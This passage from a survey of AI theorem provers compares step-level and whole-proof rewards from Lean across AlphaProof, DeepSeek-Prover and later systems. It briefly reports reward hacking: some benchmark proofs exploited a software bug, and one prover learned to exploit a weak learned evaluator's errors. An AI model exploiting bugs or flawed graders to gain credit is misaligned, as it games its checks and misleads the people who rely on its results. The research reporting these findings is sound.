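| Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system on the same Putnam problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5.3% of them. Its 88.9% on miniF2F isn't strictly comparable with AlphaProof's score, because the AlphaProof team first corrected faulty statements in the benchmark.

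Large increases in computation produced moderate gains. Raising the computation per problem from two TPU-minutes to twelve TPU-hours, a factor of 360, adds 10 to 12 percentage points on the two harder sets. Raising it to 500 TPU-days, another factor of 1,000, adds a further 15 to 17 points. At 500 TPU-days each, the 189 Putnam problems took about 94,500 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning used. Producing the 80 million training statements took another 100,000 TPU-days.

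These figures don't show whether Rute was right about efficiency, because test-time learning used at least a hundred times as much computation as the longest search in the table. Hubert and colleagues report that the success of test-time learning depended partly on the quality and number of the variants.

The team also compared versions of the network saved at different stages of training. The final version solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more search. This is good evidence that the network itself improved by learning from checked proofs, and that AlphaProof's results don't come from brute-force search alone. It doesn't show that Lean's verdicts are better feedback for training than some other kind, because every version learned from Lean.

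With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2024 the team stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released that year's problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to express in Lean that they hadn't finished translating it by the end of the first day.

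Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one for up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

AlphaProof then proved all three of these by test-time learning, which took two to three days per problem. Problem 6 was the hardest in the competition, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaProof could not solve the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

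The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the competition's rules and gave each full marks. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. It was the first medal-level result by an AI system, though AlphaProof had far more time than the students and had human help with the translation.

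Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training at this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that spending days on a problem calls for more efficient methods. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians often have to invent new ones. Even among competition problems, the team couldn't state many geometry questions in Lean because Mathlib then lacked much of the olympiad geometry they needed.

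Some of these limits have since eased. NanoProof solves 50.8% of miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. This result is much weaker than AlphaProof's, but a university group can reproduce it. Newer provers have also overtaken AlphaProof in competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam.

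DeepMind has made AlphaProof a tool for other AI agents. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an agent that could call on AlphaProof attempted 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. DeepMind has also moved into software. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that agents named AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

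## How do DeepSeek-Prover and its successors learn from Lean?

AlphaProof uses Lean to check every tactic as it is generated. DeepSeek's provers mostly use whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it afterwards. This needs far fewer exchanges with Lean, but the model doesn't receive the goals its tactics produce while it is writing. If it incorrectly predicts what the third tactic leaves to prove, all the later tactics may address the wrong goal.

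DeepSeek published three versions of its prover between May 2024 and April 2025, and used Lean differently in each.

### Version 1: Lean filters the training data

The first version, *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), aimed to address the shortage of formal proofs. The team collected 869,659 competition and exercise problems from the web and had a 7-billion-parameter model translate them into Lean. The model also graded the translations, and the team dropped those rated "fair" or "poor".

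Some translations had contradictory assumptions, which make a theorem worthless because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. One assumed that every complex number squares to −1. To catch these, the team had the model try to prove "false" from each statement's assumptions and discarded the statement if Lean accepted the proof. After both filters, 712,073 statements remained.

At least a fifth of the filtered statements were still incorrect, and a prover can waste a lot of time trying to prove a false statement. The model therefore searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, stopping when Lean accepted either. The team trained the model on the accepted proofs, used the improved model to translate and prove again, and repeated the cycle until the model stopped improving. This procedure, called expert iteration, produced 8 million statements with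 proofs.

The resulting model proved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems within 64 attempts each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4. Training used Lean only to select which proofs to keep, so the model learned nothing from a rejected proof, even if most of it was sound.

### Version 1.5: one bit for each proof

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) noted in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* that the first DeepSeek-Prover often relied on powerful tactics to find proofs by brute force, which hid the intermediate reasoning. They added comments to the training proofs with explanations in ordinary language. They also inserted the goals that Lean displays between tactics and trained the model to predict them, so that it could learn what each tactic does to a goal. The model has to work this out itself when it writes a proof without Lean.

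The team then added reinforcement learning. For each of about 4,500 theorems, the model wrote 32 proofs. Each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The algorithm compared each reward with the average of its group, as is usual when training on final answers. If Lean accepts four of the 32 proofs, each accepted proof gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each rejected one gets about −0.4.

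If Lean accepts all 32 proofs of a theorem or rejects them all, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. The team therefore chose theorems that the model could already prove on some attempts but not others.

Reinforcement learning helped only a little. With 128 attempts per problem, the score rose from 50.4% to 51.6% on miniF2F and from 15.9% to 18.2% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems. With 102,400 attempts, the gain on miniF2F was 2.8 percentage points. Earlier supervised training, largely on proofs that Lean had accepted, had raised the miniF2F score from 29.7% to 50.4%.

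### A search that rewards new goals

Version 1.5 could also use Lean's feedback on individual tactics while it worked on a problem. When Lean rejected a proof, a program cut it off at the first error and added the current goals as a comment. The model then wrote a new ending for the shortened proof.

The program could also restart from any earlier point in any attempt, so it needed a way to choose. AlphaProof makes this choice with a learned value function. Xin and colleagues instead gave the search a reward of 1 whenever an attempt reached at least one set of goals it had not seen before, and 0 otherwise. At each position, the search followed the branch with the highest value of

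W / N + √(2 ln T / N)

W is the total reward the branch has earned, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the number of tries across all branches at that position. The first term favours branches that have led to new goals, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. New goals get harder to find as the search goes on, so older results get less weight. A result from 100 tries ago has about 37% of the weight of the latest one.

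This reward measures novelty rather than progress. For the goal "2 = 3 or 2 = 2", the useless tactic `left` gets the same reward as `right`, since each leads to a goal that is new to the search. The reward only determines where the search goes next and doesn't change the model's parameters.

The search helped more when the model wrote more proofs. With 3,200 proofs per problem, the search scored 55.0% on miniF2F, and independent attempts scored 54.9%. With 102,400 proofs, the scores were 62.7% and 60.2%. Doubling that number and mixing two styles of prompt raised the search's score to 63.5%. Exact feedback on each tactic therefore made almost no difference at the smaller budget, at least when used this way.

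### Version 2: a plan and its subgoals

For version 2, which *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) presents, DeepSeek divided the work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, wrote a plan in ordinary language and a matching outline in Lean. The outline states each intermediate claim with the keyword `have` and leaves its proof as `sorry`. A toy example would be:

```
theorem demo (x y : ℝ) : 0 < x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 + 1 := by
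  have h1 : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ y ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The last line derives the theorem from `h1` and `h2`. A small prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof. When it replaced them all, the result was a complete proof of the original theorem.

The most useful cases were theorems that the small prover couldn't prove directly but could prove once DeepSeek-V3 had broken them into subgoals. The team paired each of these proofs with DeepSeek-V3's plan and used the pairs as the first training examples for a new 671-billion-parameter model, which learned to write both the plan and the complete proof by itself. The subgoals also served as extra training problems, easier than the original theorems.

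The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, again with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof and 0 if not. The model's proofs often strayed from its plan, so early in training the team added a consistency reward that penalised a proof for leaving out any of the planned `have` claims. In the toy example, the single tactic `positivity`, which can show that such an expression is positive, proves the theorem. That proof would earn the full reward for correctness but be penalised for skipping `h1` and `h2`.

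The consistency reward is the closest thing to step-level feedback in version 2's reinforcement learning, but it measures only whether the proof follows the plan, not whether the planned claims are useful. A model that proves `h1` but fails on `h2` gets no partial credit for `h1`.

The large model proved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. Planning in ordinary language raised the last figure by 10.6 percentage points, from the 78.3% that the same model reached when it wrote proofs without a plan.

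On PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems, the paper originally reported 49 solved, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Other sources give 47. George Tsoukalas, one of the benchmark's creators, explained the difference in June 2025 in the Lean community's discussion thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). He checked all 49 proofs and found them valid, but errors in two of the Lean statements had made those problems much easier than the originals. The better figure to use is 47 out of 657, the count after the statements were corrected. It excludes 13 other problems that the paper first credited to a smaller version of the model. Some of those 13 proofs exploited a software bug.

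In the same thread, the mathematician Floris van Doorn observed that Version 2 had learned to break proofs into small steps, whereas some previous models seemed mainly to find the right hints for one powerful tactic. He also quoted, as a joke, part of a proof that establishes the same facts repeatedly, including p = 2 at least three times under different names. Version 2's 1-or-0 reward gives a repetitive proof as much credit as a short one, whereas AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic on the longest branch of a proof.

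### An exact checker, but an outcome reward

Lean checks every inference in a finished proof, but in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning the main feedback is a single number for the whole proof. This feedback is therefore outcome supervision rather than process supervision, though Lean makes the test of the outcome unusually reliable.

Suppose a proof has 40 tactics and Lean finds one error, in the 39th. The whole proof gets a reward of 0. If four of the 32 proofs in the group succeeded, all 40 tactics get the same advantage of about −0.4, including the 38 that worked. The credit assignment problem is the same as in training on final answers, even though Lean has located the error.

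Training makes versions 1.5 and 2 of DeepSeek-Prover less likely to repeat the sound steps in a failed proof. AlphaProof's network and the first version of DeepSeek-Prover avoid this mistake because they learn only from successes, but they also learn nothing from those sound steps.

The reward is still much better than a check of the final answer, because a proof that Lean accepts contains no invalid step. But Lean checks only the code. Version 2 writes an average of about 6,750 tokens per problem when it plans first, compared with about 760 when it writes only the proof, so most of the longer output is probably reasoning in ordinary language. A plan containing a false claim gets the full correctness reward if the proof that follows is valid, which is the problem process supervision was supposed to remove.

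### Giving the prover Lean's error messages

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-source prover from a team led by Princeton University, makes more use of Lean's feedback. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained it to correct its own proofs. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and its previous attempt, then writes a new version. It can do this twice in the standard set-up.

The smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, proves 84.6% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, even without corrections. This is slightly better than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 80 times larger and supplied the first proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from. The table gives results without corrections or search, with the number of attempts per problem in brackets. The comparison is approximate because the teams used slightly different versions of the benchmark.

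| Prover | Parameters | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover V1 | 7 billion | 46.3% (64) | 50.0% (65,536) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 7 billion | 50.0% (32) | 60.2% (102,400) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% (32) | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Kimina-Prover | 70 billion | 84.0% (32) | 87.7% (1,024) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% (32) | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% (32) | 92.2% (8,192) |

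Kimina-Prover, released at about the same time, also reasons at length in ordinary language before writing a whole proof. It reached 92.2% with test-time reinforcement learning, which AlphaProof used on its hardest problems.

With 32 attempts per problem, corrections raised the smaller Goedel model's score to 86.7% and the larger one's to 90.4%. Without corrections, both models needed about 128 attempts to do as well. Corrections were more efficient than extra attempts, since they increased the maximum length of an attempt by only a third. They helped more on PutnamBench, where they raised the number of problems the larger model solved with 32 attempts from 43 to 57. With 184 attempts, it solved 86.

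In another experiment, Lin and colleagues allowed up to five corrections and much longer texts. The larger model then reached 92.7% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, more than it had reached with 8,192 uncorrected attempts. Its score fell significantly when they removed the error messages and told it only that a proof had failed. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had been trained with the messages. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the details of Lean's report are useful beyond the verdict.

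Goedel-Prover-V2 receives these details as input text, not as reward. During reinforcement learning, half of its tasks are to write a proof and half are to correct a failed one. Success still means that the whole proof passes, so a correction that fixes three errors out of four counts as a failure. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also revises its proofs using Lean's feedback.

Lin and colleagues also turned failed proofs into training problems. They used a Lean command called `extract_goal` to turn unsolved goals into separate theorems. Since some of these goals may be impossible to prove, they added the negations too. A failed attempt can therefore supply an easier problem for the next round of training, even though none of its steps earned a reward.

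Training also made the model's attempts more alike. Its chance of success on a single attempt rose, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts could fall. To restore some variety, the team averaged the model's parameters from before and after this training.

ByteDance took a different approach with its Seed-Prover systems. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports proofs of 121 of 155 past IMO problems and 331 of 657 PutnamBench problems, 201 of them on its lightest computing setting. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that provers like AlphaProof call Lean too often and that whole-proof models call it too rarely. The newer system works lemma by lemma, so Lean checks each intermediate result as a unit.

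Seed-Prover 1.5 also trains a separate model to turn an informal proof into a Lean outline. The training uses rubric reinforcement learning, which scores each output against written criteria, usually with a language model as the judge. Lean can check that an outline's lemmas would together prove the theorem, but not whether the lemmas are sensible to attempt. Training a model to write good outlines may therefore reintroduce a fallible judge, even when Lean checks every proof.

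### Dedicated provers in late 2026

PutnamBench no longer separates the best systems. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's prover had solved all 672 problems by 25 August 2026, after the company found and corrected errors in 28 of the Lean statements. The company had reported 637 in December 2025, when the previous best was 462. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists three other provers with reported full scores when the statement includes the answer, and one more, Midas Prover, with a reported full score when it does not.

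Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem. Its finished proofs averaged 924 lines and 18 lemmas, and each problem took about six hours and cost about $74, including failed attempts. These systems call Lean repeatedly while they work, so it is hard to say what counts as one attempt. A participant in the Lean community's Zulip chat pointed out in January 2026 that the k in "pass@k" is therefore no longer well defined.

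Specialised training is no longer necessary for strong results. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's dedicated prover solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, eight of them within the exam time. Its proof of the first problem contains 561 tactics (Axiom Math, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*). A few weeks later, Liu's *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (2026) announced that a system built entirely on general-purpose models had also solved all twelve. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) also reached state-of-the-art results in *LEAP* by building a framework around general-purpose models.

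General-purpose models have also solved harder problems. Epoch AI describes ProofBench as a private set of 100 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, with up to 40 turns for models to search Mathlib and run code. In October 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed four models with perfect scores, including Claude Opus 5.5, at $0.96 per problem.

Dedicated provers still lead on some of the hardest tests. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult theorems, most of which already have published proofs in ordinary language. Axiom's prover led in September 2026 with 264 solved. Seed-Prover had led in June with 45, though the set of problems has grown since. On 41 theorems from recent research papers, Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph solved 14 and the best general-purpose models solved 7, but that comparison is the company's own and predates the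 current generation of general models.

The leading provers' training methods are harder to establish. Logical Intelligence says it fine-tuned Aleph to prove properties of computer code, but its report on the PutnamBench run doesn't describe a training reward. The benchmark results therefore can't show whether step-level rewards are better than whole-proof rewards. Whole-proof rewards are still common among provers with published training methods, and Kim and Yun are unusual in rewarding single tactics.

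## Does rewarding each valid step work better than rewarding the finished proof?

In the most direct test so far, Kim and Yun trained the same provers with a reward for the finished proof, with a reward for each tactic, and with both. Using both usually worked best, but the gains were small, and Lean's checks of individual steps probably account for only part of them.

The experiment used two provers with 7 billion parameters each, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Another team had trained STP-Lean partly on theorems the model itself proposed. Kim and Yun first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 500,000 more proofs because its attempts were too poor for reinforcement learning. Both provers write a whole proof of at most 1,024 tokens, with no reasoning in ordinary language. Each training run used 10,000 problems and took about a day on four GPUs.

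### Turning Lean's error log into a reward

In a proof that Lean accepts, every tactic gets a reward of 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and every tactic from the first error onwards gets −0.1.

Tactics after the first error count as wrong even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as the continuation of a broken proof. OpenAI's labellers also stopped at the first mistake. The rule can be too harsh in Lean, where a proof often has separate branches and an error in one doesn't invalidate the others. Even so, results were slightly worse when Kim and Yun dropped the rule.

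The training algorithm is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard method of comparing attempts within a group. Every token in a proof gets the usual outcome advantage, based on the verdict on the whole proof. Kim and Yun add a step advantage:

step advantage = the tactic's reward − the group's average outcome reward

The extra feedback applies only to the first token of each tactic. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `simp`, so the feedback applies to the choice of method rather than the details that follow.

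Suppose the model writes eight proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts two, so the average outcome reward is 0.25. (The real runs used four proofs per theorem, and one success in four gives the same numbers.)

| Token | Outcome advantage | Step advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in an accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| First token of a valid tactic before the error in a rejected proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
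| First token of a tactic from the error onwards | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in an accepted proof | +1.73 | – | +1.73 |
| Any other token in a rejected proof | −0.58 | – | −0.58 |

Training still makes the valid steps of a failed proof less likely. It pushes them down only about 5% less than the wrong ones, and that difference applies to only one token per tactic. Good steps also appear in successful proofs, which reduces the harm. If all eight proofs open with the same valid tactic, its outcome advantages cancel exactly and its step advantages average about −0.04.

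The step reward matters more when Lean rejects every proof in the group. The outcome advantage is then zero, which leaves only the step advantage of −0.05 for valid tactics and −0.1 for wrong ones. Training therefore discourages wrong tactics twice as strongly, but it still makes valid ones less likely.

The scheme also treats slow proofs oddly. If Lean runs out of time, every tactic in the proof gets 0, which is slightly more than the −0.05 that a valid tactic gets in a proof Lean rejects.

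### The gains are about three problems

With 32 attempts per problem, STP-Lean scored 57.1% ± 0.8 on miniF2F after training with rewards for both valid steps and finished proofs, and 55.7% ± 1.0 after training with the reward for finished proofs alone. The ± figures are standard deviations. The difference is three or four of the test set's 244 problems.

| Training | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
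|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 17.2% ± 0.0 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 17.4% ± 0.6 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Step reward only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 18.3% ± 0.0 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 18.6% ± 0.3 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Both, with equal penalties for valid and wrong tactics | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 17.6% ± 0.6 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |

On ProofNet with 64 attempts, neither kind of training improved on the starting model. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, combining the step and outcome rewards beat using the outcome reward alone on every measure, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points.

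Across the two models, two benchmarks and two numbers of attempts, the combination scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. This consistency makes a small real gain likely, although most individual differences are close to the noise and the eight comparisons aren't independent. Kim and Yun don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, which could add more variation. The method adds almost no computation, since Lean has to check the proofs anyway.

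### How much is due to the step verdicts?

The runs don't show whether rewarding valid steps works better than rewarding finished proofs, because none of them rewarded validity alone. Even in the "step reward only" runs, a tactic got a reward of 1 only if the whole proof succeeded. The reward gap between a tactic in an accepted proof and a valid tactic in a rejected one was 1.05, 21 times the gap between valid and wrong tactics.

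The last row of the table is more informative. In those runs, every tactic in a rejected proof got −0.1, whether or not it was valid, so the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the whole proof, with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On miniF2F this did about as well as the full method. It scored 57.7% ± 0.2 with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, compared with 57.1% ± 0.8 and 59.2% for the full method.

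Two other variations support the same conclusion. Kim and Yun increased the penalty for wrong tactics from −0.1 to −0.5, which widened the gap between the rewards for valid and wrong tactics from 0.05 to 0.45. The miniF2F score with 64 attempts stayed at 59.2%. They also kept the original rewards but moved the step advantage from the first token of each tactic to the last, and the score fell to 57.5%, about the same as with the outcome reward alone. So on miniF2F, the position of the extra feedback in the text mattered more than whether it distinguished valid tactics from wrong ones.

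The results on ProofNet provide some support for using the step verdicts, since equal penalties lowered the score by about one percentage point, or two problems out of 186. This is weak evidence that exact process supervision helps, but it is the strongest evidence from the experiment.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A failed proof by Kim and Yun's trained model shows a limit of the method. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all functions f on the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for every a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a solver for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed because the goal involved an unknown function and all integers.

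Like `left` in the goal "2 = 3 or 2 = 2", all nine substitutions pass Lean's check, but together they bring the proof no closer. The method gives −0.1 to `omega` and −0.05 to each substitution, the same reward each substitution would have received in a proof that was one step from completion.

Accepted proofs have the reverse problem, since a pointless tactic gets the same +2.48 as the decisive one. A model could learn to pad its proofs, but this doesn't seem to have happened in Kim and Yun's runs, where average proof length stayed stable.

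If validity is the wrong thing to reward, a natural alternative is to reward signs of progress. *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports a test of three such signs. Reinforcement learning with a plain reward for success or failure raised a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover from 63.1% to 68.4% on miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem. The team then tried adding one of three bonuses:

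- A bonus based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%.
- A bonus for powerful automatic tactics, such as the algebra solver `ring`, gave 68.0%.
- A bonus for reducing the number of open goals gave 67.2%.

These results show that none of the bonuses helped much. They don't show that any did harm, because the differences amount to between one and three problems and there are no error bars. The best result is also hard to interpret, because the text explains that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but the printed formula rewards a higher count, which would favour longer proofs.

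The goal-reduction bonus can give good steps no credit. It scores each tactic as 1 minus the ratio of goals after to goals before, with a minimum of 0. Closing one of two goals therefore scores 0.5, while splitting "p and q" into two goals scores 0, even though it may be the right step. `left` and `right` each leave one goal, so both also score 0.

The team gave these bonuses only for proofs that Lean accepted, so the test addresses which correct proofs a model should prefer but not how to treat sound steps in failed proofs.

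Lean's feedback helped more when the model could read it. With the same algorithm and the same success-or-failure reward, the Kimina model reached 65.5% when it never saw Lean's messages and 68.4% when it could use them to revise its proof. Some of that 2.9-point gain comes from having a second try, but it is well above the 0.8 points gained from the best bonus.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

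Reinforcement learning has a standard way to add rewards for progress without encouraging the wrong behaviour, called potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the main result in 1999. The method gives every position a rating, called its potential and written Φ, and pays the policy for changes in the rating:

extra reward for a step = Φ(position after) − Φ(position before)

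If a developer gave a reward of 0.1 for each valid tactic, a prover could write `skip`, which does nothing, ten times and get a total reward of 1, as much as for finishing the proof. With a potential, the reward is the change in the position's rating, so `skip` gets 0. If the goal "2 = 3 or 2 = 2" has a rating of 0.6, then `right` might raise it to 0.9 for a reward of 0.3, while `left` would lower it to 0 for a penalty of 0.6.

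Over a whole attempt the ratings in the middle cancel:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

All attempts at a theorem start from the same position, so they share the same starting rating, Φ₀. If every finished proof is rated 1 and every failure 0, the total reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Detours add nothing to it, and the extra reward doesn't change the best policy.

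Kim and Yun use this theory to explain their method, with the chance of completing the proof as the ideal potential. They claim no formal guarantee, and their method departs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires one rating for each position, but their reward for an opening tactic is 1 or −0.05 depending on how the rest of the proof turns out. The theorem also concerns the total reward over an attempt, while their method credits each tactic only with its own reward. When they added the later rewards to each tactic's credit, the miniF2F score with 64 attempts fell to 57.5%.

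A deeper problem with their ideal potential is that valid steps aren't always useful. They assume that a proof fails only when a tactic produces an error, which would mean that the chance of success rises after every valid tactic. But `left` is valid and reduces the chance of success to zero, at least for a model that writes the whole proof in one go and can't undo the step.

A better potential would have to estimate whether the model can find a proof of the remaining goals. Lean doesn't compute this, so the estimate would normally come from a learned model such as AlphaProof's value function. That model could make mistakes, but the 1999 result holds for any ratings, so in theory bad ones wouldn't change which policy is best. Lean would still check the finished proofs. However, finite training may not reach the best policy, and bad ratings could slow training down or leave the model with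 a worse policy.

### When a program can identify useful steps

Some puzzles have solvers that can tell a good move from a merely legal one. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, used such solvers to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on three games. A move that the solver marks as good earns +1, an illegal move −1 and most other legal moves 0. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the good moves are those that begin a shortest solution. In Sudoku, a digit that differs from the solution earns −1 even if it breaks no rule yet. Lean can't detect this kind of legal but wrong move when a proof uses `left`.

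The gains were far larger than Kim and Yun's. The trained model solved 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 29.0% after training on outcomes alone. In Sokoban the figures were 28.4% and 12.2%, and in Minesweeper 32.6% and 4.2%.

Only part of this improvement comes from the reward. During training, the model proposed four moves at each position and a program played the one with the highest score, so the model also practised on better positions. A simpler version without this selection step still reached 22.6% in Sokoban. The two methods used different amounts of computation, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether copying the solver's moves would have worked as well.

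The accuracy of the labels mattered too. When the team randomly swapped the labels of 20% of legal Sokoban moves, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, not far above outcome training. But imperfect guidance worked for customer-service tasks, where the team replaced the solver with a stronger language model. Success on unseen airline tasks was 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for outcome training.

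These results suggest that step rewards can help a lot when they reflect how useful each step is. But in theorem proving, a program that could always identify the best next tactic would already be the prover researchers are trying to build.

A program can still detect some dead ends. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a system that proves properties of computer code by splitting a theorem into lemmas. Its training reward depends partly on the quality of the split. One of its scoring tools looks for counterexamples to a proposed lemma by trying random values. For example, x = 0 shows that 2 + x = 5 doesn't hold for every x. A counterexample proves that the step was useless, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the lemma is true.

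### Exact rewards against learned ones

Kim and Yun didn't compare their method with a learned process reward model (PRM). They explain that a PRM needs a large set of labelled steps, which didn't exist for Lean. Their experiment therefore can't show whether exact step feedback trains a better prover than learned step feedback.

In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small process reward model (PRM) for Lean, with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 1,800 expert-scored examples. It rates a proposed step from 1 to 5 for its logic, its fit with the current goal and its clarity. It is meant to pick which candidate steps to try first, and Lean still has to check those steps.

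The argument for learned rewards is that checking a whole proof in Lean gives no credit for partial progress. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests how well language models judge Lean proofs. Each model was shown 250 pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof, and had to choose the correct one in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%, and a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 9.4%. Newer models may do much better. But the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a valid proof, which Lean already does exactly, and doesn't test whether it can recognise partial progress in a failed one.

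The closest thing to a direct comparison uses verdicts on whole proofs. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. Of the three networks that later supplied rewards, the best was right 87.8% of the time. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter prover with different sources of reward and tested each version on miniF2F's 488 problems, with one attempt per problem.

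| Source of reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 53.8% ± 0.6 |
| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 62.4% ± 0.6 |
| Lean where it finished in time, best evaluator for the rest | 62.2% ± 0.8 |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 59.8% ± 0.6 |
| Best evaluator only | 59.0% ± 0.6 |
| Lean where it finished in time, weakest evaluator for the rest | 48.4% ± 0.6 |

Exact rewards beat learned ones by 3.4 points when Lean had a minute to check each proof, but most of that advantage disappeared when it had only 13 seconds. A strict time limit withholds reward from valid proofs. Milikic and colleagues rechecked proofs that had run past 60 seconds, and of those that Lean could settle within ten minutes, 58% were valid. The mixed system did as well as Lean alone and cut the time for each training step by about 31%. Lean provided about 43% of its verdicts.

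Training with the weakest evaluator left the prover worse than before. That evaluator accepted 87.6% of the prover's invalid proofs early in training and 99.6% at the end, which suggests that the prover had learned to exploit the evaluator's errors. For the best evaluator, the share rose from 17.8% to 28.9%.

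## How do learned step-level reward models work, and how do they fail?

OpenAI trained its 2023 process reward model (PRM) on step labels written by people. Most later teams have generated the labels with a program or another model, and the source of the labels affects what a PRM's score means.

### Three ways to label a step

The first way is to ask an expert whether each step is correct. This is slow for hard mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had experts mark 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad-level problems, which took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

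The experts also need a rule for what comes after a mistake. Suppose a solution gets a length wrong in step 3 and then uses that length properly in step 4. OpenAI's labellers would have stopped at step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the usual reason for stopping, that later steps inherit the error and so it is unclear whether they are correct in themselves. Pandit and colleagues' experts would have marked step 4 wrong as well. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts read every proof to the end, because the first mistake is often a slip in notation and the one that ruins the proof comes later.

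The second way to label steps uses the final answer to each problem instead of experts. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step's label is 0.75. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 PRM that other teams still use for comparison, was trained on labels of this kind.

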